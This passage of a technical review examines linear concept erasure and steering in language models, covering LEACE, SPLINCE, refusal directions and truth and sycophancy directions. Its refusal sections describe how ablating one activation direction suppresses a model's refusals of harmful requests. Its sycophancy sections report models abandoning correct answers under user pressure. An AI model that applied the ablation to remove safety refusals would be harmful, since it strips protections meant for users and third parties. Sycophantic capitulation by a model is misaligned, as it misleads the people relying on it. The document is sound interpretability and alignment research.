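The first coordinate is now 0.56 when W and Z are both 1, compared with 0.2 after LEACE. When W = 1 and Z = −1, it is 5, compared with 1.8. The average for examples with W = 1 is 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 5, or about 1, as it was before the edit.

SPLINCE restores the average by stretching the one number that remains after LEACE. This stretches any noise in that number by the same factor, so a linear classifier retrained without a penalty on large weights can do no better with SPLINCE than with LEACE. In the X-ray experiments by He and colleagues, the AUROC of retrained linear classifiers differed by at most 0.009 between the two methods.

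The stretching may help a later layer that isn't retrained. A layer that activates only when its input is above 0.5, for example, would activate at 0.56 but not at 0.2. Language models usually have fixed later layers, so SPLINCE is more relevant to them than to a new classifier trained on biographies. But the stretch grows as the correlation rises. With a correlation of 0.95 instead of 0.8, the edit would divide by about 0.1 instead of 0.36, and the rare examples in which W and Z differ would move very far from any value that occurred in training.

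SPLINCE also leaks Z. In the example, anyone who knows W can infer Z from 0.56 and 5 as easily as from the earlier 0.2 and 1.8. This is unavoidable because SPLINCE keeps both global guardedness and a linear task signal, and the impossibility result rules out having conditional guardedness as well when the labels are associated.

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* tries to reduce the overlap between concepts before erasing one of them. It scores each concept by how much a probe improves on a constant guess and measures the interference of one concept with another as

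interference of Z with W = 1 − (score for W after erasing Z) / (score for W before)

Measured by squared error, the interference in the running example is 0.64, because a linear probe explains all the variance of W before LEACE and 36 percent afterwards. The method then trains a transformation of the activations that lowers the interference, and applies an existing eraser to the result. Across its datasets and erasers, this raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy by an average of 21.89 points, with about the same leakage. The transformation can help when a model has mixed two concepts more than the data require, but it cannot remove an association between the labels themselves, so the theorem still applies to the transformed activations.

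### Lost abilities in language models

Few experiments have measured collateral damage in language models, and most of those had another purpose. Scrubbing parts of speech left most of the Pythia models worse at predicting text than a baseline that ignores context, so the damage extended well beyond grammar. In the Llama experiment on stereotypes, LEACE also weakened the effect of the factual gender score. SPLINCE suits that case because its user can choose to preserve information about this score.

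*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* tested its erasures from BERT on five behavioral tasks. Erasing negation at layer 6 lowered accuracy from 59 to 45.7 percent on one test. On another test that involved negation, BERT scored 96.3 percent before erasure, and the paper argues that this left no room to detect a drop. That is hard to accept, since a high score has plenty of room to fall. A task this easy for BERT may offer enough other clues that the model doesn't need the erased direction.

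Erasure can also improve a model's usefulness. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) applied linear erasure to document embeddings, vectors that each represent a whole text. The documents included summaries of Swiss court cases in German, French and Italian, and the task was to find the summary of the same case in another language. Erasing information about language from the embeddings improved the search in every comparison except one, where the results were already perfect. After erasure, some small models did better than larger ones.

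Unlike in the X-ray example, a document's language was unrelated to which court case it described, because every case in the test had a summary in both languages. If the German documents had mostly been about taxes and the French ones about divorce, erasing language would also have removed some information about the topic.

Kumar and colleagues suggest changing classifiers' training data in a similar way, by writing a counterpart to each example that differs only in the concept. This would also help someone using LEACE. If W and Z matched only half the time in the fitting data, the class means in the running example would be (0, 1) and (0, −1), and LEACE would delete the second coordinate and leave W unchanged. The guarantee would then apply to the balanced data but not to the original population, where W would still predict Z.

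Balancing, TC-LEACE and SPLINCE all require the editor to know which information to protect and to have labels or matched examples for it. A hospital that shares vectors for one diagnosis can do this. A general-purpose language model has no single task, so its editor would have to list everything worth keeping that is correlated with the target. To erase sycophancy without affecting politeness, for example, a researcher would need polite replies that keep disagreeing with a mistaken user and rude replies that give in, and models may rarely produce the rude kind.

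## 2024–2026: Refusal as a target of erasure

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that deleting one direction from a model's activations can suppress its refusals of harmful requests, and that adding the direction can make the model refuse harmless ones. One well-chosen direction was also enough in the earlier work on gender, but researchers there checked whether a classifier could still predict a label, whereas Arditi and colleagues checked whether the model's replies changed.

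### Prompt sets in place of labels

Unlike gender in the biographies, refusal can't be labeled until a model replies. Researchers instead collect two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and average the model's activations over each set. Subtracting the harmless mean μ₋ from the harmful mean μ₊ gives the difference-in-means direction, s.

The label Z now records which set a prompt came from. In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) took the two sets from different public datasets, so any other consistent difference between the datasets, such as topic or phrasing, also contributes to s. If the representations were linearly guarded, a linear probe could not predict which set a prompt came from, but the model could still refuse some of the prompts.

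*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter contrast between harmful prompts that the model had refused and harmless prompts that it had answered. This brings Z closer to the behavior, but harm and refusal always occur together in these data, so the difference in means cannot separate them.

### Three edits along one direction

Write c(x) for the component of an activation x along s, measured in multiples of s:

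c(x) = (x·s) / (s·s)

Because μ₊ = μ₋ + s, the harmful mean's component is 1 higher than the harmless mean's. Marshall and colleagues compare three edits that change only this component. The table shows what each edit does in an invented case where the component averages 5 for harmless prompts and 6 for harmful ones. The editor chooses the number α.

| Edit | Edited activation | Harmless average | Harmful average |
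|---|---|---|---|
| None | x | 5 | 6 |
| Activation addition, α = −1 | x + αs | 4 | 5 |
| Directional ablation | x − c(x)s | 0 | 0 |
| Affine concept editing, α = 0 | x − c(x)s + c(μ₋)s + αs | 5 | 5 |
| Affine concept editing, α = 1 | Same formula | 6 | 6 |

Activation addition erases nothing. Adding a constant does not change a covariance, so

Cov(X + αs, Z) = Cov(X, Z)

Both class means move by the same amount and stay as far apart as before. A probe trained before the edit may have its threshold in the wrong place, but a new probe works as well as the old one did. To close the gap by subtracting s, an editor would have to subtract it from the activations of harmful prompts only, which requires knowing which prompts are harmful.

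Directional ablation does close the gap. It multiplies the activation by P = I − ssᵀ/(s·s). With two classes, the cross-covariance is Σ_XZ = p(1 − p)s, where p is the share of harmful prompts, so

PΣ_XZ = p(1 − p)(s − s) = 0

This is the condition for linear guardedness, and the edit is the same as mean projection. Affine concept editing uses the same P and adds a constant, so it has the same guarantee for every value of α.

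The guarantee implies little about behavior, as the last two rows of the table show. With α = 0, every prompt has the component of a typical harmless prompt, and with α = 1, every prompt has that of a typical harmful one. A linear probe can extract equally little about Z in both cases, but if this component controls refusal, the first model should answer everything and the second should refuse everything.

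The guarantee also applies only to the layer, token position and prompts that the editor used to compute s. At another position, the two means may differ along another direction, and attention can copy that difference into the reply. Also deleting s at earlier layers can undo the guarantee even at the original layer. Concept scrubbing avoids this problem by fitting its edits in sequence.

### When directional ablation is LEACE

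The proof in *MidSteer* that directional ablation is LEACE for data with zero mean and identity covariance is short. Under those conditions, the whitening matrix W is the identity and the constant term disappears, which leaves

r(x) = x − Qx

where Q projects onto the span of Σ_XZ. Since Σ_XZ is a multiple of s, Qx is c(x)s, and the edit is directional ablation.

Real activations meet neither condition. Marshall and colleagues point out that activations are often far from zero, so a component of zero does not mean a concept is absent. Affine concept editing corrects for the mean but not the covariance.

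If the covariance is the identity but the mean is not zero, LEACE becomes affine concept editing with α = p, where p is the share of harmful prompts. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, this sets every activation's component along the refusal direction halfway between the two class means. LEACE's constant preserves the overall mean, which makes sense for hiding a label but is an odd choice for making the model stop refusing or refuse everything.

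*MidSteer* also adds a strength β to LEACE:

r(x) = x − βW⁺QW(x − μ)

The covariance with the label becomes (1 − β)Σ_XZ, which is zero at β = 1, −Σ_XZ at β = 2, and −2Σ_XZ at β = 3. If the guarantee determined behavior, the concept would disappear from the model's output at β = 1.

The experiments did not turn out that way. None involved refusal. One used LEACE to erase the concept of horses from language models. Another model rated, from 0 to 10, how strongly a concept was present in replies to prompts about it.

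| β | Covariance, as a multiple of the original | Llama 2 7B, horses | Llama 2 7B, cows | Qwen2.5 7B, horses | Qwen2.5 7B, cows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1 | 8.6 | 8.4 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| 2 | −1 | 5.0 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 8.3 |

At β = 1, both models wrote about horses almost as much as before. They stopped at β = 3, when a linear probe should again be able to predict the label. The edit changed only what the attention layers add to the residual stream, so the word "horse" in the prompt could still reach later layers through its embedding and the MLPs. That may be why exact erasure at β = 1 had so little effect. The stronger edit presumably worked by pushing activations away from horses rather than by removing information about whether the text was about them.

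The covariance correction helped protect other concepts. Without it, at β = 3, Qwen's score for horses fell only to 3.6, while its score for cows fell to 5.1.

The method that gives *MidSteer* its name replaces one concept with another. If Z₁ marks the concept to remove and Z₂ the one to put in its place, it finds the smallest affine edit for which

Cov(r(X), Z₁) = Cov(X, Z₂)

If Z₂ never varies, the right-hand side is zero and the method reduces to LEACE. Otherwise, the edited activations covary with Z₁ as the original ones did with Z₂, so the edit generally does not achieve guardedness. In a test that replaced toxicity with helpfulness in Llama 2, the edit at its highest strength lowered a toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 and hardly changed the ratings for four unrelated concepts. Steering along the difference in means at the same strength slightly raised the toxicity score, to 0.380,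 and lowered the average rating for the unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11.

### Same guarantee, different replies

Marshall and colleagues tested their edits on ten open models and used another language model to judge whether each reply was a refusal. In one example from Llama 3 8B, affine concept editing with α = 0 made the model answer both a harmful request and a request for career advice, while α = 1 made it refuse both.

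Under activation addition, the model's behavior depended more on the prompt. The algebra suggests this is because addition leaves the average harmful prompt one unit above the average harmless one, so for many values of α the model will refuse the first and answer the second.

Even with affine concept editing, the model refused harmful prompts somewhat more often than harmless ones at the same α. To make the model treat the two almost alike, Marshall and colleagues had to move the component a little beyond the class means. Every value of α gives the same linear guarantee, so the model must have been using something the guarantee does not cover, perhaps nonlinear information, information at other token positions, or a difference between the test prompts and the prompts used for fitting. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the direction may be flawed or that ablation may not fully erase the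 information.

The edits differed most clearly on Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network. A recurrent network reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, whereas a transformer looks back at earlier tokens. Given a harmful request, this model produced a string of digits and word fragments after directional ablation, but coherent text after affine concept editing with α = 0.

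The two edits differ only by a constant. A newly trained linear probe can absorb a constant into its bias, so the constant does not affect the theorem. The network's later layers are not retrained, so they cannot adjust for it. In the invented example, directional ablation moves the components from around 5 and 6 to 0, a shift several times the distance between the classes. Marshall and colleagues inspected the recurrent model's activations and found that ablation was too strong an intervention there, though it had not been in Llama 2. The paper prints one pair of outputs from one recurrent model, so it shows that this kind of failure can happen but not how common it is.

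They also tried LEACE, which should have been gentler. In preliminary experiments, it did not make refusal depend less on the prompt, and "in many cases" it made the problem worse. They give no figures or explanation. One possible cause is LEACE's constant term, which would steer the model to a point between answering and refusing unless they changed it.

Another possible explanation is a shortage of prompts. LEACE uses a linear regression to set how far each point moves. With fewer fitting prompts than coordinates, that regression can generally match every fitted label exactly, even when the labels are random. LEACE then moves the fitted prompts by the right amount, but its predictions for new prompts may be mostly noise. Directional ablation does not have this problem because it removes the whole component without predicting anything. Neither explanation has experimental support yet.

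### Eleven kinds of refusal

So far, refusal has been a single variable, but models decline requests for many reasons. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, drawn from four datasets:

- Six involve safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice.
- Two involve the model's limits, such as requests for output it cannot produce and questions that treat it as a person.
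- Two involve requests that are incomplete or have no determinate answer.
- One consists of harmless requests that sound dangerous and that the model refuses by mistake.

In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. The highest was 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes, and the lowest was −0.06, between incomplete requests and mistaken refusals. Recomputing the direction for one category from different prompts gave an average similarity of 0.96 to 0.99, so sampling noise does not explain the differences. The safety directions formed one cluster, and the directions for limits and unclear requests formed another.

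The cosine similarities are good evidence that the refusal directions differ, but weaker evidence that they share a component. Ten of the 11 directions start from the same pool of harmless prompts, which could explain a cosine of 0.5. If the means of two refusal categories and the harmless pool are equally far from one another, they form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine of 0.5. This would happen even if nothing distinguished refusals in general from other prompts.

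The directions might also differ because the prompts are about different subjects. Joad and colleagues sorted the prompts into 18 subject areas and found that each of the 11 categories covered many of them, with politics and law appearing in all 11. They also rewrote prompts to invite a different kind of refusal on the same subject, recomputed the direction, and added it to Gemma's activations. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, adding the new direction raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewritings produced smaller shifts toward the intended reason, and two produced none. The baseline for these counts was the unedited model, and a comparison with the old direction would have tested more directly what the rewriting changed.

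### One control for many directions

Despite these differences, adding any of the directions strongly enough made the models refuse nearly everything, with a few exceptions. Half of the 200 test prompts called for a refusal. At the highest strength, Gemma refused 92 to 100 percent of the prompts it should refuse and 93 to 100 percent of those it should answer, depending on the direction. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, the direction for incomplete requests was less effective than the others.

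This is weak evidence for a common mechanism, because any direction that makes a model refuse everything will give the same score. The results at lower strengths are more informative. The direction for treating the model as a person led Gemma to refuse all the prompts it should refuse and 66 percent of those it should answer. The direction for help with crimes, at half the strength, led it to refuse 98 and 66 percent. The two directions therefore seem to produce a similar trade-off, but at different strengths.

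The exact figures are less certain. According to the paper, the test set was balanced so that each unedited model refuses half of each group, but one of the tables for Llama lists starting refusal rates of 44 and 26 percent.

The directions also affected the reasons the models gave for refusing, which a simple count of refusals would not show. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with either of the two directions for the model's limits, all 25 test replies cited those limits. With three of the safety directions, all 25 cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where the direction for treating the model as a person most often produced safety refusals.

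Joad and colleagues attribute the common trade-off to a core of shared features. Using sparse autoencoders, they ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, and listed the top 1,000 for each of 11 kinds of refusal. At each of the three layers examined, between 878 and 893 features were on all 11 lists. This may overstate the sharing, because most features are inactive on any given prompt, and those that are never active all tie at a difference of zero and could fill the lower places on every list. A steering test supports the idea more directly, since adding the average direction of ten top features produced a similar rise in both kinds of refusal, while random features had a much weaker effect.

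### Deleting the safety direction

Joad and colleagues deleted a direction computed from safety prompts and tested each category of refusal separately. In Gemma, at most 15 percent of refusals remained in the safety categories, compared with 34 to 45 percent in the four categories for limits and unclear requests. This difference suggests that refusal is not one variable with one direction, because deleting such a direction should affect every kind of refusal similarly.

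They describe the remaining refusal rate in those four categories as roughly 0.3 to 0.5 in all three models, but some of the rates for Llama and Qwen were only 0.11 to 0.28. The figures for these two models are also harder to interpret, because the test used prompts that Gemma had refused, and there is no figure for how many of them Llama and Qwen refused before the edit.

Some of the remaining refusals may not be refusals in the usual sense, because the classifier that scored the replies often counted requests for clarification as refusals. Even a model with no tendency to refuse cannot transcribe a recording that the user never attached, and might sensibly ask for it.

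The linear theory gives a way to calculate how much of one category's signal should survive when an editor deletes another's direction. If the two directions have a cosine of ρ, the share of the second gap between class means that remains is

√(1 − ρ²)

If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, deleting one leaves 87 percent of the gap for the other. Gemma's direction for a general set of safety prompts has a cosine of 0.23 with its direction for treating the model as a person, so deleting the first would leave 97 percent of the gap for the second. A linear probe could easily detect a gap that size. Guarding a label that distinguishes the 11 kinds of refusal from one another and from ordinary answers might require deleting as many as 11 directions.

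Yet deleting a safety direction also removed more than half of Gemma's refusals in every non-safety category. This effect is far larger than one would expect from these cosines, so the different kinds of refusal probably share some of the later computation.

Deleting any one of the 11 directions satisfies PΣ_XZ = 0 for the prompts and activations used to compute it. But when Joad and colleagues deleted them one at a time from Gemma and tested the model on a mixture of all the categories, each deletion turned at most 14 percent of refusals into answers. Deleting the direction for general safety prompts turned less than 2 percent, while deleting another direction, computed from a different selection of safety prompts in the same dataset, turned 76 percent. Both deletions have the same linear guarantee for their fitting data, so the guarantee doesn't indicate which deletion will work.

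### Harmfulness and refusal

According to Joad and colleagues, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) also showed that several independent directions can control refusal. These directions form what the paper calls "concept cones", regions that contain many effective directions. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) argues that a model represents whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it.

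The usual contrast between harmful prompts that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers mixes harmfulness with refusal. Joad and colleagues also had harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, so they could vary refusal while holding harmfulness fixed. The table shows cosine similarities between pairs of directions in Gemma, first for directions from the large set of training prompts and then for comparisons with directions from a separate set.

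| Directions compared | Training prompts | Separate set |
|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast, and refused versus answered harmless prompts | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Refused versus answered harmful prompts, and refused versus answered harmless prompts | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The first row suggests that the usual direction has more to do with harmful content than with refusal in general, which is also how Joad and colleagues interpret it. The second row compares two directions that both separate refused prompts from answered ones, with harm held constant. If the model had one refusal direction whatever the reason for refusing, these two directions should be similar.

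The direction for refused harmless prompts was the least stable, with an average similarity of 0.77 between versions computed from different samples. That instability would lower the figures somewhat, but not to 0.28. The groups may also differ in other ways, since harmless requests that a model refuses tend to sound dangerous.

Deleting the usual direction could therefore reduce refusals in two ways. It could cause the later layers to process harmful requests as if they were harmless, or it could preserve the information that a request is harmful but disrupt the model's use of it to produce a refusal. The first would also affect other tasks that depend on recognizing harm, such as warning a user about a dangerous plan. Counting refusals would not show which of the two had happened.

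## 2023–2026: Truthfulness and sycophancy as targets of erasure

Researchers who want a more truthful model have to decide which of three properties they mean:

- whether a statement is true
- whether the model believes it, in the limited sense that it gives the same answer to a neutral question
- whether the model says what it believes

A model that learned a popular myth from its training text may repeat it, making a false statement that matches its belief. A sycophantic model may give up a correct answer under pressure without any change in belief. Erasing information about whether statements are true would make it harder for a model to tell true statements from false ones, which is rarely the goal. Someone editing a model to make it honest is interested in whether its statements match its beliefs.

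The third property is hard for linear methods to handle. Suppose one coordinate of an activation records whether the model believes a statement (1 for yes, −1 for no) and another records whether it asserts (1) or denies (−1) the statement. The model is honest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and dishonest at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). LEACE leaves these four points unchanged because the honest and dishonest classes both have mean zero. A linear direction for honesty appears only if the network also computes whether the two coordinates match, or if the data are unbalanced. For example, if the model asserts every statement in a dataset, only (1, 1) and (−1, 1) occur, and the "honesty" direction is the belief direction.

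### Truth directions and the word "not"

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied truthfulness in Meta's LLaMA-2 models. They wrote sets of short, uncontroversial statements, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and negated versions containing "not".

To find where the models represent truth, Marks and Tegmark asked LLaMA-2-13B to judge the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They then replaced the model's activations, one at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto, which makes the statement true. Activations at the end of the statement, including its closing punctuation, affected whether the model chose "TRUE" or "FALSE". Marks and Tegmark studied these activations because the model has processed the whole statement by that point.

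Within each set of simple statements, true and false ones separated clearly along the top two principal components. The directions of separation often agreed between sets, but in the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, statements about cities and their negations separated in opposite directions. These directions became perpendicular in later layers and eventually aligned. Similarly, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter one.

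Marks and Tegmark suggest that the activations contain a second feature besides truth, such as how closely two things are associated. Paris and France are closely associated, so association goes with truth in "Paris is in France" and with falsehood in "Paris is not in France". In a simple version of this account, let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let k be the strength of the association signal relative to the truth signal:

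affirmative statement: (t, kt)

negated statement: (t, −kt)

The two difference-in-means directions are then proportional to (1, k) and (1, −k), and their cosine similarity is

(1 − k²) / (1 + k²)

This is −0.8 when k = 3, 0 when k = 1 and 0.8 when k = 1/3, so the observed sequence would occur if association weakened relative to truth in later layers.

With k = 1, deleting the direction fitted on affirmative statements leaves the gap between true and false negated statements intact. Deleting a direction fitted on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements removes the first coordinate and achieves linear guardedness over the mixture. But the association coordinate remains, and together with whether a statement contains "not", it reveals whether the statement is true. This conditional leakage matters because a language model has access to the "not".

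Marks and Tegmark found that the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability of its text was 0.85 for statements about cities but −0.63 for the negated ones. A truth direction that works for both sets therefore cannot be measuring probability alone.

Marks and Tegmark also compared ways of computing the direction. Difference-in-means probes generalized about as well as other probes, but their directions had more influence on the model's output. With these directions, Marks and Tegmark made models treat false statements as true and true statements as false. This kind of edit changes a concept's value without erasing the concept. By contrast, Tiwari and colleagues deleted truth-related features in the experiment described earlier.

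Researchers still disagree about how general truth directions are. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) cites several researchers, including Marks and Tegmark, who find a universal representation of truth, and cites Orgad et al. (2025) and Poulis et al. (2026) for the view that representations are local to particular kinds of truth.

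Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show one way a truth direction could arise. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. The model first memorized individual facts and much later learned to separate true from false linearly, which helped it predict the text that followed. They report supporting evidence from pretrained language models. A direction learned this way would indicate whether the surrounding text is reliable, which is closer to the first property than to whether the model's output matches its beliefs.

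### Inference-time intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make models state the truths they already represent. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They paired the questions with the benchmark's listed answers to get 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labeled true or false.

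An attention layer consists of many heads, each of which moves information between tokens in its own way. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on the output of every head in LLaMA 7B. Many did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3 percent accuracy. The intervention then edits only the best heads, at every token of the answer:

x_new = x + Σ_h Q_h(a_h + ασ_hθ_h)

Here a_h is the output of head h, Q_h is the matrix that maps that output into the residual stream, θ_h is the truthful direction for that head, and σ_h is the standard deviation of activations along that direction. Whoever edits the model chooses the strength α.

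Since α, σ_h and θ_h are the same for every input, the edit adds one fixed vector to the residual stream at each layer it affects. Like activation addition for refusal, this shifts the true and false means by the same amount, so it erases nothing where the vector is added.

The intervention raised the truthfulness score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. Stronger interventions made answers more truthful but less helpful. A model can avoid every falsehood by replying "I have no comment", so the benchmark's main score also accounts for how informative the answers are.

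Li and colleagues found that their probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than LLaMA 7B's own answers, which they interpret as a gap between "knowing" and "telling". The comparison favors the probes, however, because they only classify answers as true or false and can get half of them right by guessing, whereas the model has to write an answer.

*Inference-Time Intervention* also trained a second probe orthogonal to the first. This probe did better than chance, so the paper concluded that truth occupies a subspace instead of a single direction. Researchers had drawn the same inference from INLP before R-LACE showed that it can be wrong.

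### Agreeing with both sides

A less sycophantic model should still agree with users who are right. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tests this by presenting a model with opposite views on each topic in separate conversations. A model that agrees with "Cats are better than dogs" may have that preference, but if it also agrees with "Dogs are better than cats", it is probably deferring to the user.

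Buchan, an independent researcher, tested a compressed version of Llama 3 8B on 25 topics. The model was prompted to act as a friend in a casual conversation and to answer YES or NO before explaining. Buchan computed two averages of the layer 8 activations, one from just before replies that agreed and one from just before replies that disagreed. Buchan then subtracted the first average from the second and added twice the difference during generation.

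On seven topics, the model had agreed with both sides at an average rate of 93.2 percent. Steering reduced that agreement by 89 percent. Agreement with true statements about established facts, such as that the Earth is round, started at 95.7 percent and fell by 14 percent. (In a comparison by category, this fall is 20 percent, apparently because the category includes a true statement that the model had endorsed only 55 percent of the time.) The usual sycophancy test presents only the false side, so it would not have detected the harmful drop in agreement with true statements.

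Some loss of agreement with true statements was likely, because the direction contrasts agreement with disagreement whether or not the user is right. The small size of the loss is more surprising. Buchan found that activations for agreement with true statements and agreement with false ones varied along different directions, with a similarity of 0.153 compared with 0.317 for random divisions of the same data. But the steering vector overlapped almost equally with both sets of directions, so its angle could not explain why steering affected the two kinds of agreement differently.

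The nonlinear layers after the edit probably explain why it lowers the odds of sycophantic answers more than those of true ones. If the log-odds of a YES depended linearly on the layer 8 activation, adding a fixed vector would lower them equally for every statement. Buchan's averages imply drops of about 4.8 for the sycophantic answers and 1.6 for the true ones. This calculation is rough, since averages hide differences between statements, but the gap is large. Buchan suggests that the edit's effect may change as the model generates its reply, or that a few attention heads carry the distinction.

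The damage also depended on the prompt. With a neutral prompt, the model rarely agreed with either side of the seven topics, so there was almost no sycophancy to remove. Yet steering at half the strength lowered its agreement with true statements from 100 to 70 percent, compared with a drop of 3 percent in the casual conversation.

Six of the seven sycophantic topics were matters of taste. The experiment therefore shows that steering can reduce deference on topics such as tea and coffee, though it also somewhat reduces agreement with facts. It does not test whether steering stops a model from endorsing false statements about established facts, because this model almost never did so even before steering. Buchan also tried Mistral 7B, but its agreement fell only from 96 to 85 percent, too little for a useful comparison.

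### A direction that disappeared under cross-validation

Researchers should check that a direction for giving in to pressure exists before they edit it. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) reports such a check on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, which found no usable linear direction. Both models are tiny by current standards.

They asked each model trivia questions and challenged its answers with simple doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal or a report that everyone else disagreed. The models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 41.8 and 43.1 percent of cases. Simple doubt worked best on Qwen, and the emotional appeal worked best on Llama.

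Aamir and Bin Adil computed a direction from questions on which a model sometimes gave in and sometimes held firm. For each question, they took the difference between the model's average activations in the two cases, measured at the last token before the second answer, and then averaged these differences over questions. In a pilot with 52 exchanges from 13 questions, this direction separated Qwen's two kinds of reply with an AUROC of 0.81.

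They had scored the direction on the data used to compute it, however, which can make pure noise look informative. Suppose the activations have d independent coordinates and the labels are random, with n examples in each class. The difference in means then separates its own fitting data by roughly

√(2d/n)

standard deviations. With 1,536 coordinates and 26 examples per class, that is about 11, enough for a nearly perfect score. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, which is presumably why the pilot score was only 0.81.

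Aamir and Bin Adil then held out one question at a time, computed the direction from the others and scored it on the held-out question. They compared the result with scores from shuffled labels and set a threshold of 0.70 in advance for a usable direction. As a control, they used the same procedure to detect whether the prompt contained a challenge.

| AUROC | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
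| Full sample, scored on its own fitting data | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| Full sample, held-out questions | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Control direction, held-out questions | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Qwen's score was barely above what shuffled labels could produce, and Llama's was below it. The perfect control scores show that the procedure can find a direction, but the control was very easy because prompts with a challenge are longer and contain different words. Aamir and Bin Adil estimate that a true score of 0.62 to 0.65 would have exceeded the shuffled-label thresholds.

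The models always chose the most likely next token, so the prompt determined whether they gave in. The information needed to predict the second answer was therefore somewhere in the network. The experiment shows only that little of it could be read from a single direction at the last token. Because no direction met their standard, Aamir and Bin Adil did not try deleting one.

### A few attention heads

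The best evidence for a usable direction in small models comes from Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, objected to the models' answers and trained probes to detect when a model had abandoned a correct answer. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream reached 99.6 percent accuracy. They then steered each model away from sycophancy using probe directions from different parts of the model. The table shows how often a correct first answer became incorrect.

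| Edit | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random vectors in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe directions in attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

The result is substantial for Llama but weak for Gemma. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of the benchmark. If that was the test set, Gemma reversed 35 of its 86 correct first answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it.

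Genadi and colleagues conclude that attention heads are a better place to intervene than the residual stream. In Llama, though, adding a fixed vector to a head's output, as inference-time intervention does, has the same effect as adding a corresponding vector to the residual stream. Some set of residual-stream edits would therefore work just as well. The researchers may have found better directions by using the heads, or the heads' advantage may come from editing several layers at once, since the residual stream was tested one layer at a time.

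They also compared their directions with the truthful directions of Li and colleagues. Steering toward truth made both first and second answers more accurate but did not reduce the rate of reversals. Steering against sycophancy reduced reversals and had little effect on accuracy. The average cosine similarity between the two kinds of direction in the heads was −0.22. The negative sign is expected, since one direction points toward truth and the other toward giving in, but the overlap is small. These results are some of the clearest evidence that truth and resistance to pressure are separate targets.

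### Several kinds of sycophancy

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) distinguish agreeing with a wrong claim, agreeing with a correct one and praising the user. They first checked that the model gave the right answer to a neutral prompt, so they wouldn't mistake ignorance for sycophancy. If a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees, the response counts as sycophantic agreement. If the model adds "You are brilliant", it also counts as sycophantic praise.

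In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose after layer 30. The praise direction stayed nearly at right angles to both.

These results rule out a single direction for all sycophancy, but they could arise without a separate feature for sycophantic agreement. Suppose the model represents only whether it agrees (a = 1 or −1) and whether the claim is correct (c = 1 or −1), with activation (a, kc) and all four combinations equally common. Comparing agreement with incorrect claims to all other examples gives a direction proportional to (1, −k), and doing the same for agreement with correct claims gives (1, k). The cosine between them is (1 − k²)/(1 + k²), the same formula as for negation. It is near 1 when k is near 0, before the model has computed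 whether the claim is correct, and falls to 0.07 when k is 0.93. In this case, deleting the sycophantic direction would also delete part of the general signals for agreement and truth.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered each behavior separately. In Qwen3-30B, adding the sycophantic direction changed sycophantic agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the larger of the changes in the other two behaviors averaged 1.0 point. But the unedited model already agreed with every correct claim and almost no wrong ones, so even a general push toward agreement could raise sycophantic agreement but not genuine agreement, and a general push toward disagreement could lower genuine agreement but had little sycophantic agreement to lower. These limits could explain much of the apparent selectivity.

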